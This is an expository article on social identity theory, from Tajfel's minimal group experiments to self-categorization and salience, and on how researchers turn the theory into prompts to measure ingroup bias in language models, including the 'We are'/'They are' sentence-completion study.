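# Social identity theory and group bias in language model outputs

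## What social identity theory says and when a group becomes salient

Social identity theory is a social psychology theory of how group membership shapes the way people judge and treat one another. Tajfel and Turner (1979) set out its standard form in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. They argued that people draw part of their self-concept, called their social identity, from the groups they belong to, and therefore want those groups to compare well with others. A group a person belongs to is an ingroup, and a group that contrasts with it is an outgroup. People will favour even an ingroup with no history or shared interests, provided that something in the situation makes the group salient, meaning active enough to guide what they notice and do.

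Since 2023 researchers have applied these ideas to language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next. Developers train a base model only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has further training to follow instructions, as a chatbot does. A prompt is the text a user or researcher gives to either kind of model, and a persona is an identity the prompt assigns, such as "you are a conservative voter". Using a design from experiments on people, researchers can write a prompt that places a model in one group and names another, then measure whether the output favours the first.

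### The minimal group experiments

In the 1960s, the leading explanation of conflict between groups was that they compete for scarce resources. Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes for people to discriminate. According to Reicher (2016), he planned to start with a baseline that included almost nothing except group membership, then add conditions until discrimination appeared. To Tajfel's surprise, people discriminated even in the baseline condition.

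*Prejudice* (Brown, 2011) describes a study that came close to showing that a group label alone produces bias, two years before the full report of the minimal group experiments. Rabbie and Horwitz (1969) split Dutch schoolchildren who didn't know each other into "green" and "blue" groups and had them rate each other. The children favoured their own group when a coin toss was to decide which group got transistor radios and which went without. When the children had only the colour label, the ratings seemed to show no bias, and the two researchers concluded that a label alone was not enough to produce it. They later added more children to the label-only condition and found some bias there too.

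Tajfel, Michael Billig, R. P. Bundy and Claude Flament published their experiments in 1971. In the first, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, 64 boys aged fourteen and fifteen from one school, in groups of eight, estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. The experimenters then labelled each boy an "overestimator" or an "underestimator" at random, but told him the label was based on his answers. In a second experiment, the boys judged twelve paintings and were assigned, again at random, to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group". Each boy was told only his own group. He then filled in a booklet, dividing points worth a tenth of a penny each between two other boys, identified only by code number and group. He could never give points to himself. Groups like these, based only on an arbitrary label, are called minimal groups.

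Each page of the booklet held a payoff matrix, two rows of numbers from which the boy chose one column. The top number went to one recipient and the bottom number to the other. In one of the matrices that Brown reproduces, the top row runs from 18 down to 5 and the bottom row from 5 up to 18. Every column adds up to 23, so the boy's choice affected only how the points were divided. On average, boys in the Klee group chose a split between 14 to 9 and 13 to 10, which gave their own side a lead of three to five points out of a possible thirteen. In this matrix, the column that gives the ingroup the most points also gives it the widest lead, so the choices cannot show which of the two a boy wanted.

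In another matrix, those aims conflict. Here are five of its thirteen columns, as a boy in the Kandinsky group saw them when his group was in the bottom row.

| Points to ingroup member | Points to outgroup member | Total | Ingroup lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| 16 | 19 | 35 | −3 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |

The choice that gives the ingroup the most points gives the outgroup even more. A boy who wants his side ahead has to move down the table, which leaves his own side with fewer points. The experimenters also gave him the same matrix with the groups exchanged, so that the first column gave 25 points to his side and 19 to the other. In that version, the largest ingroup gain, the largest total and the largest lead are all in the same column.

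A boy's choices in the two versions together show his motive. If he cares only about ingroup gain, he picks the first column both times. If he cares only about the lead, he picks the last column in the version shown above and the first column in the exchanged one. If he cares only about equality, he gives each recipient 13 both times. Real choices fall between these extremes, and researchers compute "pull scores" from the distance between paired answers to measure how strongly one aim draws a person away from another.

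On the version in the table, the Kandinsky boys' average choice fell between 13 points for each side and 12 for the ingroup to 11 for the outgroup. The ingroup recipient therefore got six or seven points less than he could have had. Brown takes this as a case of maximising difference, and Tajfel and Turner concluded from several experiments that participants cared more about the lead over the outgroup than about ingroup profit. But the average is only just past equality, so much of the sacrifice on this one matrix could reflect a preference for fairness, which Tajfel and Turner also counted as an influential strategy. The textbook by Lumen Learning illustrates the result with a boy who gives 8 points to his own side and 3 to the other when he could have given 13 to each. The matrix does include that option, but the typical choice favoured the ingroup far less.

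Further results are harder to explain by fairness. Participants chose columns with a higher total when both recipients were ingroup members than when both were outgroup members. They withheld points from the outgroup even when giving them would have taken nothing from their own group. Billig and Tajfel (1973) told participants that the groups were assigned at random, so they had no reason to think fellow members shared their tastes or skills, but they still favoured their own group. In a later study by Turner, participants dividing money or points between themselves and an anonymous person kept relatively less when that person belonged to their own minimal group.

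### From categories to a motive

Tajfel's article for general readers, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970), opened with the claim that "the mere fact of division into groups" seems to be enough to produce discrimination. This described the result but didn't explain it, and by Reicher's count Tajfel and John Turner took another four years to develop an explanation. Hornsey (2008) finds it paradoxical that a theory so focused on social context grew out of an experiment that removed all of it.

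Tajfel and Turner began by distinguishing two poles of behaviour. At the interpersonal pole, how two people treat each other depends wholly on their characters and their relationship. At the intergroup pole, it depends wholly on the groups they belong to. Neither pole occurs in pure form, but old friends come close to the first, and soldiers of opposing armies in battle come close to the second. The theory is about what moves people towards the intergroup pole and what they do when they are near it.

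Social identity theory starts with the idea that people sort the social world into categories, and that this sorting distorts what they see. Tajfel showed the distortion with lines. When the shorter lines had one label and the longer lines another, people exaggerated the difference in length between the two sets. Eiser (1971) later found the same effect with opinions. Participants rated how permissive statements about drugs were, and those who believed the statements came from two different newspapers saw a wider gap between the permissive and restrictive ones.

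A person who sorts people into categories belongs to one of them, unlike a person who sorts lines. Tajfel and Turner made identification with that category a condition of everything that follows in their theory. The person must have made the membership part of their self-concept; it is not enough for others to define them as a member.

According to social identity theory, a group gains or loses prestige only through comparison with particular other groups on attributes that people care about. The situation has to allow the comparison, and the outgroup has to be relevant. Similarity and proximity both help make an outgroup relevant.

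Finally, the theory holds that people want to think well of themselves and, because their group is part of the self, want it to do better than other groups on something that matters. Later writers call this the need for positive distinctiveness. It explains the odd choices in the booklets. Points were the only dimension on which a Klee boy could compare Klee with Kandinsky, and Klee compared better with a smaller sum and a lead than with a larger sum and no lead.

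Turner tested the argument on groups whose members worked together. He had 144 male undergraduates discuss an issue in teams of three, supposedly as a measure of verbal intelligence, and then rate their own team's work and a rival team's. Arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own team over the rival more than science students did. Some measures showed more bias against a similar rival than against a dissimilar one, as the theory predicts, but the effect depended on whether the students thought the difference in ability between arts and science students was settled. Tajfel and Turner called these data "relatively complex" and claimed support for only some of their expectations.

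Most of Tajfel and Turner's chapter is about groups that compare unfavorably with others. Members of these groups can respond in several ways. One is to leave the group, or at least stop thinking of themselves as members, which Tajfel and Turner call individual mobility. This may help the individual, but it doesn't help the group.

Members can also change the terms of the comparison, a strategy called social creativity. In a study by Lemaine (1966), children who had to build a hut from worse materials than their rivals laid out its surroundings and sought credit for that. A group may also treat a devalued attribute as a positive one, as in the slogan "Black is beautiful", or compare itself with a group that is worse off. In social competition, members instead try to overtake the other group on the dimension where they are behind. If that dimension involves scarce resources, open conflict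 is likely.

People choose among these responses according to what they believe about the social order. If individuals can cross the boundary between the groups, members of the low-status group tend to choose mobility. If they cannot, their response depends on whether they can imagine a different ranking. Tajfel and Turner give the example of two football teams that finish first and second in a league. Nobody disputes which has the higher status, but the rivalry continues because next season could reverse the order. People who regard a hierarchy as fixed and legitimate may accept their place in it and even rate the dominant group above their own.

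The theory therefore predicts that members will favour their own group when they identify with it, face a relevant rival, and have a measure on which their group can come out ahead. It does not predict that every group favours itself on every measure.

### Self-categorization and the conditions for salience

Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and the 1979 chapter explains little about which of them will govern behaviour at a given moment. Turner took up that question with Michael Hogg, Penelope Oakes, Stephen Reicher and Margaret Wetherell in *Rediscovering the Social Group* (1987). In their self-categorization theory, people can define themselves at different levels, as "I", as "we" in contrast to "them", or as human beings in contrast to other animals. Self-categorization here means the middle level, at which people see themselves as members of a group and not as distinct individuals.

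When people think of themselves as members of a group, they adopt its standards as their own. An officer who is thinking as an officer, for example, wears the uniform, follows orders and distrusts the enemy. Turner and his colleagues called this change depersonalization and stressed that people redefine the self rather than lose it. They also used it to explain social influence, arguing that people look to fellow members, especially typical ones, to learn what is correct. Abrams and colleagues tested this claim in a conformity experiment in 1990.

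The theory's account of salience adapts an idea from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. People use a category when it is accessible to them and fits what they are looking at. Accessibility depends on what a person brings to the situation, such as habits, current goals and the value they place on the group. Brown gives the example of a lecturer facing a class. When colleagues sit at the back to assess the teaching, the lecturer is most aware of the division between staff and students. On other days the lecturer may be more alert to who speaks English as a first language. The lecturer rarely thinks of the students as "Catholic" or "Protestant", because few of them are religious and the labels would not tell them apart.

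Fit has two parts. Normative fit is the match between what people are doing and what the perceiver expects of the category. Even if a set of students stands out clearly from the rest, an observer who expects science students to work hard will see them as "science students" only if they work hard. Comparative fit concerns only the pattern of differences between people. Turner and his colleagues measure it with the meta-contrast ratio, which is the mean difference between people in different categories divided by the mean difference between people in the same category.

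Suppose that three members of one group hold attitudes of 2, 2 and 3 on some scale, and three members of another hold 5, 6 and 6. The average difference is 3.33 for the nine pairs of people from different groups and 0.67 for the six pairs from the same group. The ratio of the first average to the second is 5.0, so the division into two groups fits well. If the second group's attitudes were instead 3, 4 and 4, the differences within each group would stay the same, but the average difference between groups would fall to 1.33 and the ratio to 2.0. Group membership would then be a much poorer guide to a person's attitude.

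The ratio also depends on who else is present. If three newcomers with attitudes of 8, 9 and 9 join those six people, the ratio for the boundary between the newcomers and the original six is about 5.7, while the ratio for the boundary within the six remains 2.0. Other things being equal, the two rival groups within the six should begin to see themselves as one.

The ratio can also be calculated for one person to show how typical they are of their group. In the first example, the member at 2 differs from the other group by 3.67 on average and from fellow members by 0.5, which gives a ratio of 7.3. The member at 3 is closer to the other group and has a ratio of only 2.7, so they are less typical.

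Experiments support this account. Gaertner and colleagues (1989) had people work in two groups of three, then brought the groups together under one of three arrangements. In the first, each group kept its own side of the table and its label. In the second, members of the two groups sat in alternate seats, agreed on a common name and worked for a joint prize. In the third, everyone sat at separate tables and worked alone. In the first arrangement, 80 per cent of participants still saw two groups. In the second, 72 per cent saw a single group, and bias in favour of the original group was the lowest of the three.

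People's goals also affect which categories they use. In a study by Stangor and colleagues (1992), participants usually mixed up statements by people of the same sex, which suggests they had categorized the speakers by sex. When asked to choose a media representative, they relied more on style of dress. But when the useful categories were sex and ethnicity, neither direct instructions nor an indirect hint changed which one participants used, so it seems long habit can outweigh an experimenter's prompting.

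### What later research supports and disputes

People's tendency to favour their own group, even a minimal one, is one of the more reliable findings in social psychology. Brown counts more than twenty replications in several countries. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, cites a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied. It also summarises Pechar and Kranton's 2017 review of four decades of work. The review's most consistent result is that favouritism grows when the experimenter makes the group identity more salient, for instance by giving members a common fate.

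Ingroup favoritism is reliable but not large. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, pooled experiments in which people could give something up to help others. Overall, people favored ingroup members over outgroup members by 0.32 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small to medium effect. With a difference of this size, people's treatment of the two groups still overlaps a great deal.

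The evidence that people favour their own group is stronger than the evidence that they do it to feel better about themselves. If that is their motive, discriminating should raise self-esteem, and people with low self-esteem should discriminate more. These two predictions make up the self-esteem hypothesis. There is some evidence for the first. Lemyre and Smith (1985) found that participants in a minimal group who could discriminate had higher self-esteem afterwards than those who could not.

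Rivera et al. (2024) summarise the wider evidence. A 1998 review by Rubin and Hewstone found more studies supporting the first half of the hypothesis than the second, and suggested that researchers had too rarely measured the self-esteem that comes from group membership. Two years later, Aberson and colleagues combined 113 effect sizes from 34 studies and found that people with high self-esteem showed more favouritism than people with low self-esteem, the reverse of what the second half predicts. Turner never accepted the hypothesis as part of the theory, partly because people with a poor social identity can also leave the group or change the comparison. His defence is fair, but it makes the motive harder to test.

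Researchers also dispute what favouritism implies about attitudes to the outgroup, since people can give their ingroup more while feeling goodwill towards both groups. Tajfel and Turner already held that disparaging an outgroup is distinct from hostility towards it, and expected open hostility mainly where one group blocks another's attempt to distinguish itself. Marilynn Brewer (1999) argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice* that much discrimination comes from attachment to the ingroup and does not require ill will towards anyone else.

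Balliet and colleagues reached a similar view by adding a comparison with strangers whose group was not stated. People cooperated more with ingroup members than with these strangers, but did not clearly cooperate less with outgroup members than with the strangers. Without a neutral comparison like this, researchers cannot tell whether a gap between two groups comes from favoring one or disfavoring the other. Some experiments find less discrimination when people hand out fines than when they hand out money, but according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, only a few studies confirm this pattern and others do not find it.

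One of two rival explanations that do not rely on social identity comes from the Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, who held that people favour fellow members because they expect fellow members to favour them. Participants in the usual minimal group experiment cannot reward themselves, but each receives what the others allot, so they can expect to benefit from fellow members' favouritism. Karp and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, removed this dependence by telling some participants that their own payment was fixed, and those participants showed no favouritism.

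The pooled data of Balliet and colleagues partly support both sides. Favouritism was 0.42 standard deviations when people's outcomes depended on each other, and 0.19 when one person gave and the other only received. Expected reciprocity therefore seems to explain a good share of the favouritism, but a small preference remains when people can't expect anything in return.

The other rival explanation is that participants followed a perceived norm. Gerard and Hoyt (1974) suspected that the experiment had, in effect, told participants to favour their group. The booklet gave no information about the recipients apart from their groups, so a cooperative participant might well conclude that groups were supposed to matter. Tajfel answered that this doesn't explain why participants competed, since a hint that groups are relevant could equally have led them to share fairly or to join forces and extract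 as much money as possible from the experimenters. Tajfel and Turner added that few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did failed to follow it consistently.

Their answer is stronger against the idea that participants were merely obeying than against the idea that people bring to the laboratory a rule that one should side with one's own group. Berkowitz (1994) found that participants perceived a demand to favour the ingroup and acted on it, and half of them identified the group labels beside the matrices as its source. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that reminders of loyalty or competition increase the favouritism, while reminders of equality reduce it. The objection is relevant to any experiment that states a group label and then asks for a choice, whether from a person or a language model.

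### Salience and priming

Priming a category does not always make it salient. Priming means exposing someone to words or images connected with a category, often without drawing attention to them, to try to influence a later judgement. In self-categorization theory, a prime can make a category more accessible but does not improve its fit, and a category that does not fit the situation may never come into use. A prime may also activate a stereotype of other people without leading the person to identify with any group.

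Early results suggested that priming had strong effects. Devine (1989) flashed words at American participants for 80 milliseconds each, too briefly to read. Those shown mostly words stereotypically linked with Black people later judged a character's ambiguous behaviour as more hostile, and their own level of prejudice seemed to make little difference. Lepore and Brown later found that prejudice did matter, with less prejudiced participants rating the person more positively after such primes.

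Skowronski and colleagues (1993) found that an explicit label and a hidden prime can have opposite effects. Participants who read a story about a man explicitly labeled "mentally retarded" judged him more kindly, since people can correct for a label they can see. Those who had only seen related insults scattered through an earlier word list generally judged him more harshly.

Studies that prime people's own identities have replicated poorly. In the best-known one, Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady (1999) reported that Asian American women did better on a mathematics test after questions about their ethnicity and worse after questions about their gender. Moon and Roeder (2014) repeated the experiment and found no effect, while Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014) found one only among participants who knew the stereotypes.

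The first Many Labs project repeated thirteen published effects in 36 samples and found no support for the claim that seeing an American flag makes Americans more conservative. This result gives reason to doubt that a faint reminder of an identity will reliably change what people do. It does not undermine the minimal group experiments, in which participants knew which group they were in and saw both labels on every page.

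## How the theory is turned into prompts and predictions

To test a language model for group bias, researchers write several versions of a task, such as finishing a sentence, dividing points or answering a question. The versions differ only in a cue, which is any element that signals group membership. One version usually mentions no group and serves as the identity-neutral baseline. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adds one sentence about membership to the model's instructions and a group label beside each of the other participants' answers, and keeps the rest of the prompt byte-for-byte identical across versions.

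### Five kinds of cue

The simplest cue is a pronoun, which implies a group without naming it. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". They call it ingroup solidarity if the "We are" sentences are more often positive, and outgroup hostility if the "They are" sentences are more often negative. The wording follows the theory's contrast between "we" and "them", so the pronoun loosely stands in for self-categorization. But "We are" also opens company apologies and business websites, so a difference in tone may partly reflect the kind of document in which each phrase is common. In written Mandarin, the plural "they" has a feminine form, so the pronoun can name a group as well as imply one. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) includes this form among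 its cues.

Assigning a persona puts the model in a real group. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", with 165 identities that range from Yankees fans to undocumented immigrants. The persona stands in for identification with the group, but the instruction only defines the model as a member from outside, and Tajfel and Turner did not consider that enough. Real groups also have reputations, so a model with a conservative persona may write harshly about liberals because it has learned how conservatives write. A model that imitated conservatives well but had no group bias would produce the same text.

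An arbitrary label avoids this problem by creating a minimal group. Soffer and colleagues tell the model, "You have been assigned to Group Blue," and that the others are in Blue or Green. They chose colours because letters can suggest grades or a ranking. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reshuffles names such as Blue and Gold for every simulated society, so that no label carries a meaning. The label represents categorization alone, which Tajfel tried to isolate in his experiments with Klee and Kandinsky paintings.

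Researchers use labels to mark other agents as ingroup or outgroup. An agent here is a language model that takes actions, often among other models. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) gives each of twenty agents the label Kappa or Tilon and has them choose whether to compliment, criticise or cooperate with one another. These labels provide the outgroup the theory needs for a comparison, but only if the model also knows its own group. Labels can also refer to real differences. Soffer and colleagues label some peers "AI assistant" and others "human participant", so the model actually belongs to one of the groups rather than playing a role.

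Details about a user can indicate the user's group, but they don't state the model's own. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signal a user's group in four ways. They state that the user's name is, say, Tyrone, state that the user is a Black male, translate the question into African American Vernacular English, or put an earlier conversation before the question. They ask only for advice that should not depend on race or gender, so they can count any difference between groups as bias. But if the model has no group, it has no ingroup to favour. The closest human counterpart is how people categorize someone else, as in the priming experiments. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, distinguish this kind of study from those that ask a model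 to take on a group's perspective. The two are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "persona" for both.

### What the prompts leave out

Most prompts supply little of the accessibility and fit that make a category salient for people. A one-line assignment to Group Blue gives the model no history with the group and no reason to value it, and researchers rarely measure what the model learned about the word "Blue" in training. The labels also lack fit because the Blue and Gold participants have not done or said anything that could match them. Some designs add behaviour, such as Chen's, in which agents read a log of ten earlier rounds with group tags on every allocation. If the Blue agents mostly gave to other Blue agents, the label fits what they did.

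The motive for positive distinctiveness has no counterpart in a language model, and many prompts could not detect one anyway. When a model must split exactly ten points between an ingroup and an outgroup recipient, every extra point for the ingroup also increases its lead over the outgroup, so the choice cannot show whether the model favors the gain or the lead. The payoff matrix in which every column added up to 23 has the same problem.

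### A worked example

Consider an allocation prompt, invented for illustration:

> You are participant A1 and you are in Group Blue. The others are in Group Blue or Group Gold. Divide ten points between A2 (Group Blue) and A3 (Group Gold). You keep none of them.

A researcher could run it in the five versions below. The numbers are invented and represent averages over many runs. The gap is A2's points minus A3's.

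| Version | Model's group | Recipients as shown | Points to A2 | Points to A3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group | None | A2, A3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | +0.6 |
| Label hidden | Blue | A2, A3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | +0.6 |
| Label shown | Blue | A2 (Blue), A3 (Gold) | 7.4 | 2.6 | +4.8 |
| Labels swapped | Gold | A2 (Blue), A3 (Gold) | 3.4 | 6.6 | −3.2 |
| Placeholder | abc | A2 (Blue), A3 (Gold) | 5.4 | 4.6 | +0.8 |

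The label effect is the change in the gap caused solely by showing the recipients' labels. Here the gap is 4.8 points with the labels shown and 0.6 points with them hidden, so the label effect is 4.2 points. Chen calculates the same kind of difference and calls it the cue effect.

A2 receives 0.6 points more than A3 even when the prompt mentions no groups, perhaps because A2 comes first. Without this baseline, a researcher would have counted those 0.6 points as favouritism. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) randomises the order of other agents' answers to avoid the same problem. In the version with the label hidden, the prompt places the model in Group Blue but does not identify the other members. A gap other than 0.6 points in this version would have meant that merely mentioning groups affects the split.

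The swapped version tests whether the model favours its own group or just the word "Blue". Only the model's membership changes, so a preference for "Blue" or for the first recipient still benefits A2, while ingroup favouritism now benefits A3. Half the difference between the two gaps measures the favouritism: (4.8 − (−3.2)) / 2 = 4.0 points. Their average, 0.8, is the preference for A2 that doesn't depend on the model's group. The gap was already 0.6 before any labels appeared, so the labels themselves add 0.2, and the simple label effect of 4.2 overstates the favouritism by the same amount. Soffer and colleagues ran a full colour swap of this kind.

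With the placeholder, the prompt still assigns the model to a group and shows both recipients' labels, but neither recipient shares the model's group. The gap of 0.8 matches the pull towards A2 found with the swap. A gap near 4.8 would have meant that shared membership was not needed to produce the result. The placeholder must not also appear beside A2, because "abc" would then be another minimal group. Prama and colleagues, who use real identities, replace the identity with "abc" for a different purpose. "Consider yourself abc. We are so" removes the identity's meaning and keeps the pronoun, while another version keeps the identity and changes "We" to "They".

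These five versions do not show whether the model favours Blue or disfavours Gold. To find out, a researcher needs to pair each kind of recipient with someone whose group is unstated, as in the human experiments that included strangers. Soffer and colleagues similarly compare ingroup, outgroup and unlabelled participants, but they caution that models may assume unlabelled participants are human, which would make the baseline not entirely neutral.

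Adding a record of earlier interactions makes it possible to measure a history effect. Suppose the model also reads a log of ten rounds, and the gap with the label shown rises from 4.8 to 6.8 points. The history effect, with the label held constant, is then 2.0 points. The log may also identify A2 as a Blue player even if the final question does not, so Chen includes versions in which the recipients have new aliases that the model cannot link to the log.

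The result may also depend on details unrelated to groups. Chen repeats the experiment with four different wordings, and compares a task in which the model can keep points for itself with one in which it cannot. Weeber and colleagues collect three responses to each prompt because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Agents that share a history do not choose independently, so Chen counts each society, rather than each agent, as one observation.

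### Predictions and what would count against them

If the theory applies to models, an arbitrary label should be enough to produce bias. A swap-corrected effect close to zero, across several models and wordings, would be evidence against this prediction. A statistically nonsignificant result is not enough, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. Before claiming that an effect is absent, Chen tests whether it is reliably smaller than one point in either direction. A defender of the theory could still argue that the model never identified with its group. Chen has agents rate their identification with each group from 1 to 7, but these ratings are weak evidence because they are themselves responses to a prompt.

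The bias should disappear when the label is hidden. If it survived, and the model had no other way to work out the groups, that would count against the theory, but the test is weak. In Lee's hidden condition, the agent never sees the other agent's label, and no agent can favour a group it cannot recognise, whichever theory is right. Turner makes a stronger claim in his account of salience: people can know someone's group and still not act on it when the category does not fit the situation. A better test would keep the labels visible and give the recipients records of behaviour that either match the labels or cut across them. Equal bias in both versions would count against the theory.

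Bias should also grow as the groups become more distinct. *Truth or Tribe* replaces arbitrary labels with personas and defines the ingroup and outgroup by the personas' similarity in meaning, so distinctness can vary by degrees. Bias that stayed flat or fell as the personas grew further apart would count against the prediction. But the human theory also allows the opposite result, since a group that is too similar can threaten the ingroup's distinctiveness. *More Similarity if Different, More Difference if Similar* uses that idea to interpret attitudes towards Belarusians and Chechens. A researcher who can choose between the two ideas after seeing the data can explain either result, so the predicted direction needs to be fixed in advance. Using persona similarity also brings back an explanation that Billig and Tajfel worked to exclude, namely that people favour those who seem to share their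 tastes.

Threatening the group's standing should increase bias, as it does in people according to *Gender favoritism in derogatory and non-derogatory political discourse*. In the worked example, a researcher could tell the model that Group Blue scored below Group Gold on a test. The prediction would fail if this raised the gap no more than equally bad news about an unrelated group. Testing the effect of material conflict is different. In one of Lee's conditions, each agent can perform only a few of the most helpful actions, which makes help scarce but does not threaten the group's standing. Chen scripts rounds in which the other group excludes, blames and robs the agent's group, so an agent that then gives the other group less may simply be retaliating.

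Finally, the bias should shift when a different identity becomes salient. *Determinants of automatic age and race bias* reports that people's automatic evaluations changed after they learned that researchers would compare age groups or racial groups and then stated which group they belonged to. A similar test could place the model in both Group Blue and Group Circle, with A2 in Blue and Square and A3 in Gold and Circle. The model should give more to A2 when told that researchers will compare Blue with Gold, and more to A3 when told that they will compare Circle with Square. The prediction fails if the same recipient receives more both times. A further version should mention the colours or shapes without any comparison, in case the model simply favours whichever label it read last.

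### Design, description and explanation

Researchers can use social identity theory to decide what to vary in a test without assuming that the theory is true of models, and the results can still contradict it. Before collecting any data, Lee used self-categorization theory and a theory of competition over resources to predict the direction of the results. Chen used Tajfel's minimal groups to test whether identity is needed to explain the behaviour.

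Researchers can also use the theory to describe patterns in model outputs. Prama and colleagues use "ingroup" and "outgroup" for measurable differences in output, and state that the terms do not imply that models have social identities. Lee calls one pattern "structurally consistent" with the effect of salience in people. Savcisens (2025) similarly uses "as if" in the title *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*. These descriptions require only that the outputs resemble human behaviour, whatever the cause.

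Using social identity theory to explain a model's output, rather than only to predict it, means claiming that the model favours Blue because it has categorized itself as Blue, and perhaps because something in it works like a need for Blue to compare well. Other explanations predict much of the same output. Savcisens considers it likely that models picked up the bias from their training data. Soffer and colleagues suggest that a model can inherit traces of human group behaviour from text without inheriting the motive. They do not know whether their sentence about group membership induces something like self-categorization or only an association between a label and an expected answer.

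To choose between explanations, researchers need a case where the explanations predict different results. Chen scripts a history in which the agent's own group favours the other group. An agent with a fixed preference for its own group should resist that example, while an agent that copies what it has seen should follow it. But in self-categorization theory, members also adopt their group's norms, so following the example could be consistent with the theory too. To separate self-categorization from copying, a researcher would also have to show the agent the same behaviour from people outside its group and see whether the agent follows them just as readily.

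## Sentence completion with "We are" and "They are"

Hu and colleagues ran the largest test of group bias in language models, giving their "We are" and "They are" prompts to 77 models. These range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Gemma and OLMo, released in early 2024. *Nature Computational Science* published the paper online in December 2024 and in print in 2025.

### From sentences to odds

A base model can continue from the two-word prompt alone, and in this test it generated up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Instruction-tuned models tend to answer such a bare request with the same few sentences, so the researchers gave them a random sentence from a large collection of web pages as context, then asked for a sentence starting with one of the two phrases. The random sentence makes the answers more varied, and it should not favour either pronoun because it comes from the same pool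 for both.

The researchers discarded very short sentences and any that shared a run of five words with another. These checks generally removed 40 to 70 per cent of the raw output. The researchers generated sentences until they had at least 1,000 usable ones per pronoun, and analysed 2,000 for each model. A small language model trained on Twitter posts then classified each remaining sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Ten other ways of scoring sentiment gave broadly similar results.

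For each model, Hu and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate how a feature changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. In the regression for ingroup solidarity, the outcome is whether a sentence is positive:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ × ingroup + β₂ × variety + β₃ × length

Here p is the probability that the sentence is positive, and "ingroup" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. Variety is the number of different words in the sentence divided by the total number of words. The regression controls for variety and length in case one pronoun leads to longer or more repetitive text. The regression for outgroup hostility has the same form, but its outcome is whether a sentence is negative, and "They are" sentences are coded as 1.

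The odds of a positive sentence, p / (1 − p), are the probability that it is positive divided by the probability that it is not. The odds ratio, e raised to the power β₁, is the number by which these odds are multiplied when "They are" is replaced with "We are". An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same for both pronouns.

Across the 56 models that received the bare two-word prompt, the pooled odds ratio for ingroup solidarity was 1.93. The paper describes this as "We are" sentences being 93 per cent more likely to be positive, which is easy to misread because the increase is in the odds, not the rate. If 40 per cent of "They are" sentences were positive, their odds of being positive would be 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of 1.29 for "We are" sentences, which is a rate of 1.29 / 2.29, or about 56 per cent. Reading "93 per cent more likely" as an increase in the rate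 would give 77 per cent.

The pooled odds ratio for outgroup hostility was 2.15. At that ratio, if 20 per cent of "We are" sentences were negative, about 35 per cent of "They are" sentences would be.

The pattern held in most of the 56 models when each was tested separately. All but four showed significant ingroup solidarity, and all but six showed significant outgroup hostility, even with a strict significance threshold to account for the 112 tests. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones in the same family, and only very slightly more hostility.

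### The human baseline and the effect of tuning

To see how people use the two phrases, Hu and colleagues collected sentences with the same openings from four bodies of web text that developers commonly use to train models. They filtered and scored these in the same way as the models' sentences. The pooled odds ratios were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility, somewhat below those of the models. Solidarity did not differ significantly from this baseline in 44 of the 56 models, nor did hostility in 42. Hu and colleagues call the baseline the human average, but it is an average of web pages, including news sites, Wikipedia and Reddit, and does not measure how the writers feel about their groups.

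Instruction-tuned models that received the longer prompt had lower odds ratios, mostly below 2, and several showed no significant bias. The tuning may not explain these lower ratios, because the models also had a different prompt. Among the few models that could answer both prompts, changing the prompt alone lowered both biases in AI21's Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct but raised both in Google's text-bison.

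A fairer comparison matches tuned models with base models of the same family and size. Across three such pairs, instruction tuning lowered outgroup hostility but had no significant effect on ingroup solidarity. Preference tuning, which trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better, was associated with reductions in both. But the preference-tuned models again had the longer prompt, which may account for part of the reductions.

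### Changing the training text

Savcisens attributed the bias to training text, and Hu and colleagues tested this explanation in their second study by changing the text. Training a large model from scratch on unbiased text would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned twelve small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families. This meant training the models further on a smaller body of text, in this case Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats.

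Both biases grew in every model. The pooled odds ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 for solidarity and from 1.83 to 6.50 for hostility. If 20 per cent of "We are" sentences were negative, a hostility odds ratio of 6.50 would mean that about 62 per cent of "They are" sentences were negative, compared with 31 per cent at 1.83. The paper describes the models as "roughly five times more hostile", although the odds ratio increased by a factor of about 3.5.

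Fine-tuning also changed the content of the sentences. Before fine-tuning, the smallest GPT-2 model generated a sentence describing "they" as "capable of acting as an agent of change". After fine-tuning on Republican posts, it generated "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and after fine-tuning on Democratic posts, "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

After fine-tuning, sentences with either pronoun were less likely to be positive, but the drop was smaller for "We are" sentences. Measured solidarity therefore more than doubled even though the models wrote less positively about "us". This can happen because both measures compare "We are" only with "They are", not with a neutral subject.

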